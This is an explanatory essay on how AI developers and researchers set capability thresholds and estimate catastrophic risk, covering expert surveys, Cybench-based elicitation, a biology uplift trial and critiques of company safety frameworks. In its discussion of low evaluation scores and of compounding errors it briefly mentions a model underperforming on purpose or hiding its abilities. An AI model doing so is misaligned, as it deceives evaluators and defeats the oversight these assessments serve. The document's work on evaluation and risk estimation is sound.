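A developer that uses a capability threshold still needs an estimate of risk. Suppose it would tolerate a 0.1% annual chance of some disaster, and only models with a certain ability could contribute to it. If releasing a model with that ability would create a 5% annual chance of the disaster, the developer can accept at most a 2% probability that its model has the ability. If the annual chance would be 0.5%, it can accept up to 20%. Without an estimate of that annual chance, the developer can't work out how sure it needs to be that the ability is absent, or how strict its evaluation should be.

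*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with statements about thresholds from −2 to 2. The experts mildly agreed that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (average 0.54), though private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08) while the others averaged 0.70. Experts overall were neutral (exactly 0) on a strict rule against developers releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable.

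### From evaluation results to a decision

The method that takes the least work is to compare a new model with an earlier one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model the developer has already judged safe, the developer treats it as safe too. If the two score about the same and the earlier model was safe only because of its safeguards, the new one needs the same safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) adds that a model with only modest improvements may not need deeper testing if it is far from any threshold.

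However, small improvements can add up. On the earlier illustrative curve for dangerous ability, a score of 14 corresponds to a 1% chance of harm and a score of 38 to a 10% chance. Eight releases, each three points better than the last, would raise the score from 14 to 38, although no single step looks large. A developer can avoid missing the total increase by always comparing new models with the same reference model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers also decide in advance how much total improvement or time can pass before they test in depth.

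For more capable models, developers look for a bottleneck, meaning a step that most would-be attackers can't manage. If experts believe, for example, that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. If it can't, the bottleneck remains and the developer concludes that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This conclusion depends on whether the experts chose the right bottleneck. A model that fails the test may still help attackers in a way nobody tested, and attackers may be able to combine two models that fail at different steps.

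Developers often decide what counts as passing by giving the same questions to human experts. In system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models) from early 2025, OpenAI compared its deep research system with medical professionals on virology problems, and Anthropic compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with people at several levels of expertise on questions about biological weapons. If a novice using the model performs well below the experts, the developer takes this as evidence that expertise is still a bottleneck.

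An expert baseline is easy to explain, but it is an estimate from a sample. Suppose ten experts average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% interval for the average runs from 49% to 71%, so a cautious developer would set its cutoff at 49%. More seriously, the average expert's score may not be the relevant one. If someone who scores 40% knows enough to carry out an attack, even the cautious cutoff is too high. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the method assumes risk becomes unacceptable only as ability approaches the expert level.

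A low score can therefore rule a capability out if the test covers something an attacker needs, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the attacker may need other things as well. Developers usually respond to a high score with precautionary safeguards or more realistic tests. This is reasonable when a needless test does far less harm than a missed danger.

Low scores also need more checking than high ones. A model may score poorly because it refuses to answer, because the evaluators used poor prompts, or because it underperforms on purpose. Developers therefore test versions of the model that rarely refuse, and some leave a margin for better tools that appear after release. A developer that expects such tools to add eight points within a year should lower a cutoff of 60 to 52.

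Few AI safety frameworks contain numerical thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. A model crosses this threshold if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The threshold is measurable, but they found no argument in OpenAI's framework that its thresholds are at the right level to keep the remaining risk tolerable.

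The assessed version of Anthropic's framework said its safeguards should make it "highly unlikely" that people with realistic access and resources could consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Because this goal was stated in words, one reader could take it to mean a 10% chance and another 1%. On the illustrative curve, the cutoffs for those two readings are 24 points apart.

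### Why past outcomes are scarce

Severe harms are rare, so there is almost no outcome data to fit a curve to. If some kind of attack hasn't occurred in twenty years, its annual probability could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Attackers have had capable AI systems for much less than twenty years, and two years without an attack are consistent with an annual probability of up to 78% at the same confidence level. If no system at any score has contributed to the harm, logistic regression can't estimate a slope.

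Safeguards and decisions to withhold systems also distort the record of outcomes, as they do for any selected group. Attackers and defenders change as the models do. Murray and colleagues point out that if successful attacks become more common while AI systems improve, it is hard to attribute the increase to a particular level of ability. Reports of real AI incidents are also too few for statistical analysis.

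Researchers could settle where to set a cutoff by giving AI systems of increasing ability to people who want to build weapons and counting how many succeed, but that experiment would be unethical. Regulators who calculate a benchmark dose for a chemical can run a similar experiment on animals and count how many fall ill. Legal and safety constraints limit even simulations of weapons-building, so evaluators replace the dangerous materials and targets with harmless ones.

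### Asking experts for the curve

Without outcomes, researchers can ask experts to estimate the success curve. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. In their scenario, criminals attack a large company, and they studied only the step in which the criminals create and deploy malicious software. The experts assumed the earlier steps had succeeded and the criminals had full access to the AI system.

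The researchers based the score on Cybench, the set of computer security challenges that Liu and colleagues also used. Each challenge comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five relevant challenges, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest challenge their AI system could solve. They gave a starting point of a 25% chance of success for criminals without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

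The procedure is called the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate." In a two-hour online workshop, the experts spent 15 minutes on each challenge. They read a description, wrote an estimate with their reasons, discussed the estimates within their group for five minutes, and gave a final number. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce a consensus. The researchers then averaged the final estimates.

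The researchers invited twenty experts, of whom seven completed the estimates. They then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The table shows the averages of the remaining five, three in Group A and two in Group B.

| Fastest human time for the hardest challenge solved | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
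| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest challenge, individual answers ranged from 38% to 75%. Murray and colleagues summarize the results as a 30–35% chance with the AI systems available at the time, which could reliably solve only the easier challenges, and a 40–65% chance with a system that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

Suppose a regulator would tolerate up to a 50% chance of success at this step. Linear interpolation between Group A's average estimates gives a cutoff at a challenge of about three hours and ten minutes. Using the average of all five experts raises it to about four hours and twenty minutes. Group B's estimates never reach 50%, so under them no Cybench result would require a restriction.

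The groups disagreed about what the challenges show. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a system that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that Cybench's problems are isolated, while real attacks involve many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use AI systems well. More Cybench results would not settle the disagreement, because both groups assumed the same results. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more challenges of this kind won't help, and that researchers need tests closer to real attacks.

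The discussions also made the answers less independent. On the four-hour challenge, the experts in Group A first answered 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60% after talking. Treating all five final answers on the hardest challenge as independent gives a 95% interval for the average of about 35% to 81%. This interval is probably still too narrow, since the experts had formed two camps.

Group A's average also fell slightly between the 42-minute and the two-hour challenge. One expert thought the longer challenge was tedious and required less creativity. Solving a challenge that takes people longer therefore doesn't always mean a system is more dangerous, just as longer tasks were not always harder in METR's data.

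Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the time for discussion short. Some experts felt pushed to raise their estimate with each challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty. The experts also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the challenge once or every time. They made somewhat different assumptions about these points, which may explain part of the spread in their estimates.

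### From one step to the whole risk

The chance of success at one step isn't yet a risk. Murray and colleagues published a fuller method for SaferAI in December 2025, which estimates the expected damage from a complete scenario:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The method has six stages. Analysts first choose scenarios that differ in attacker, target and type of attack. Their example categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and favour those that have been common in the past or that AI could change most. They then divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate and set values for a world without AI, using historical records where available.

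Next, they assign a benchmark to each quantity that AI might change. The benchmark should contain realistic tasks that the best systems can't yet do. Experts then estimate the quantity for about five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task a system can do more than nine times out of ten. For each level, they give a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from these estimates and calculates the damage each time, which produces a range of possible totals. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so that if an expert is pessimistic about several steps, the total reflects this.

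An invented example shows why the whole scenario matters. Suppose twenty criminal groups each make ten attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success chances of 50%, 25% and 40%, so 5% of attempts succeed. That makes ten successes a year, which cause $50 million in damage at $5 million each. If AI raises the second step's chance to 50% and lets each group make fifteen attempts, 10% of 300 attempts succeed. Yearly damage triples to $150 million, although neither of the inputs that AI changed more than doubled. A regulator willing to tolerate $100 million in yearly damage could set the cutoff at the benchmark result where the estimate reaches that amount.

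Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three chances could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 2 when the errors are unrelated, and by about 3.4 when they share a cause. A shared cause is plausible, because if evaluators fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system hides it, every step that depends on its scores will seem harder than it is.

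The method can underestimate risk for other reasons. It leaves out routes to success that the analysts didn't think of, and it captures uncertainty about average damage better than the chance of an extreme loss. It also assumes that the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

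Producing the estimates for one scenario can occupy scarce experts part-time for up to a month, so the researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates resembled those of one of the two human groups. Its estimates from two benchmarks of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model is consistent but doesn't show that it is accurate. The five simulated experts also share the same blind spots, because one model played them all.

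In another check, the researchers secretly changed three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch bad estimates for a world without AI, where there is some historical data. It doesn't show that experts can predict how a more capable AI system would change those numbers. To test that, Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people, and to compare other predictions with security firms' records of attacks.

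### What one laboratory trial can add

Such experiments measure intermediate outcomes, which are closer to harm than a benchmark score is but are themselves harmless. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology, some with AI systems from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. On the primary endpoint, 5.2% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

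These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −9 to 6. AI could have made success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. This trial is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out one that a developer would care about.

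The result is still more informative on this question than expert opinion, because people attempted the work. Evaluators could use it to interpret cheaper tests. If the AI systems matched human experts on written questions but gave novices little help in the laboratory, high scores on those questions alone wouldn't show that the bottleneck was gone.

The trial compares novices with and without AI of one generation, so it can't show the score at which AI help would start to matter. To set a cutoff, researchers would have to repeat the same work with AI systems of clearly different ability. Four levels of ability and a group without AI, at 320 people each, would take 1,600 novices. Even then, if success remained rare, the results would give only a rough curve of novices' success against AI scores.

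The trial is also weak evidence about later models, which may score higher than every system it tested or have new abilities, such as watching the work through a camera and correcting mistakes. Users also get better at working with AI. Trials take so long to run and publish that developers may have replaced the tested models by then.

Even a precise result would not be a probability of harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a trial gives participants a clear goal, materials and a laboratory, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. But a small trial may miss help that matters to a few unusually able people. The Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the general level of risk, since they are too expensive to repeat for every model.

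### How much should developers leave to judgement?

Critics of the frameworks object more to how hard the judgements are to check than to the use of judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that followed the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%.

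No company stated in its framework how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI was more specific than most about severity, setting a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but it did not state what probability of such an event it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. None set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

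Some thresholds also depended on what competitors did. Anthropic's framework allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applies it, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards, and the cutoff rises without anyone deciding that more risk is acceptable.

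Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and the grading involved subjective judgement. They also work at SaferAI, which promotes numerical risk modelling, and they based their criteria on its risk management framework. A low score therefore partly measures distance from SaferAI's approach. The absence of a stated probability is easier to verify than the scores, and it matters whichever approach one prefers.

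The experts in the Oxford survey had similar concerns, strongly agreeing that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44). They rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and slightly opposed leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). But Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are.

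Developers argue for flexibility because the methods change quickly. The Frontier Model Forum argues that any method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety may be valid, and that real assessments often can't follow a fixed sequence of tests. It considers fixing the method in advance sometimes undesirable, because evaluators often discover a flaw in a test only when they run it. If a benchmark turns out to contain broken tasks, a developer that had committed early to a cutoff would also make worse decisions than one that could change it.

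This is a good argument for letting developers repair a test, but a weaker one for letting them choose the cutoff after seeing the score. A developer could publish its cutoff and reasons beforehand, then record and explain every later change. Outsiders could then tell a repaired test from a relaxed standard. The experts surveyed wanted outside verification more than any other quality of a threshold (1.56), and cared much less about thresholds being numerical (0.62).

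Developers can sign the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. For each major risk, signatories define tiers in terms of a model's capabilities and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The Code allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, and lets developers set the numbers.

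Other laws may discourage developers from setting precise cutoffs. As Stelling and colleagues report, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to act at "meaningful uplift" is harder to fine than one that promises to act when novices succeed 20% more often. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers counters this incentive only if the EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, rejects tiers that nobody could measure.
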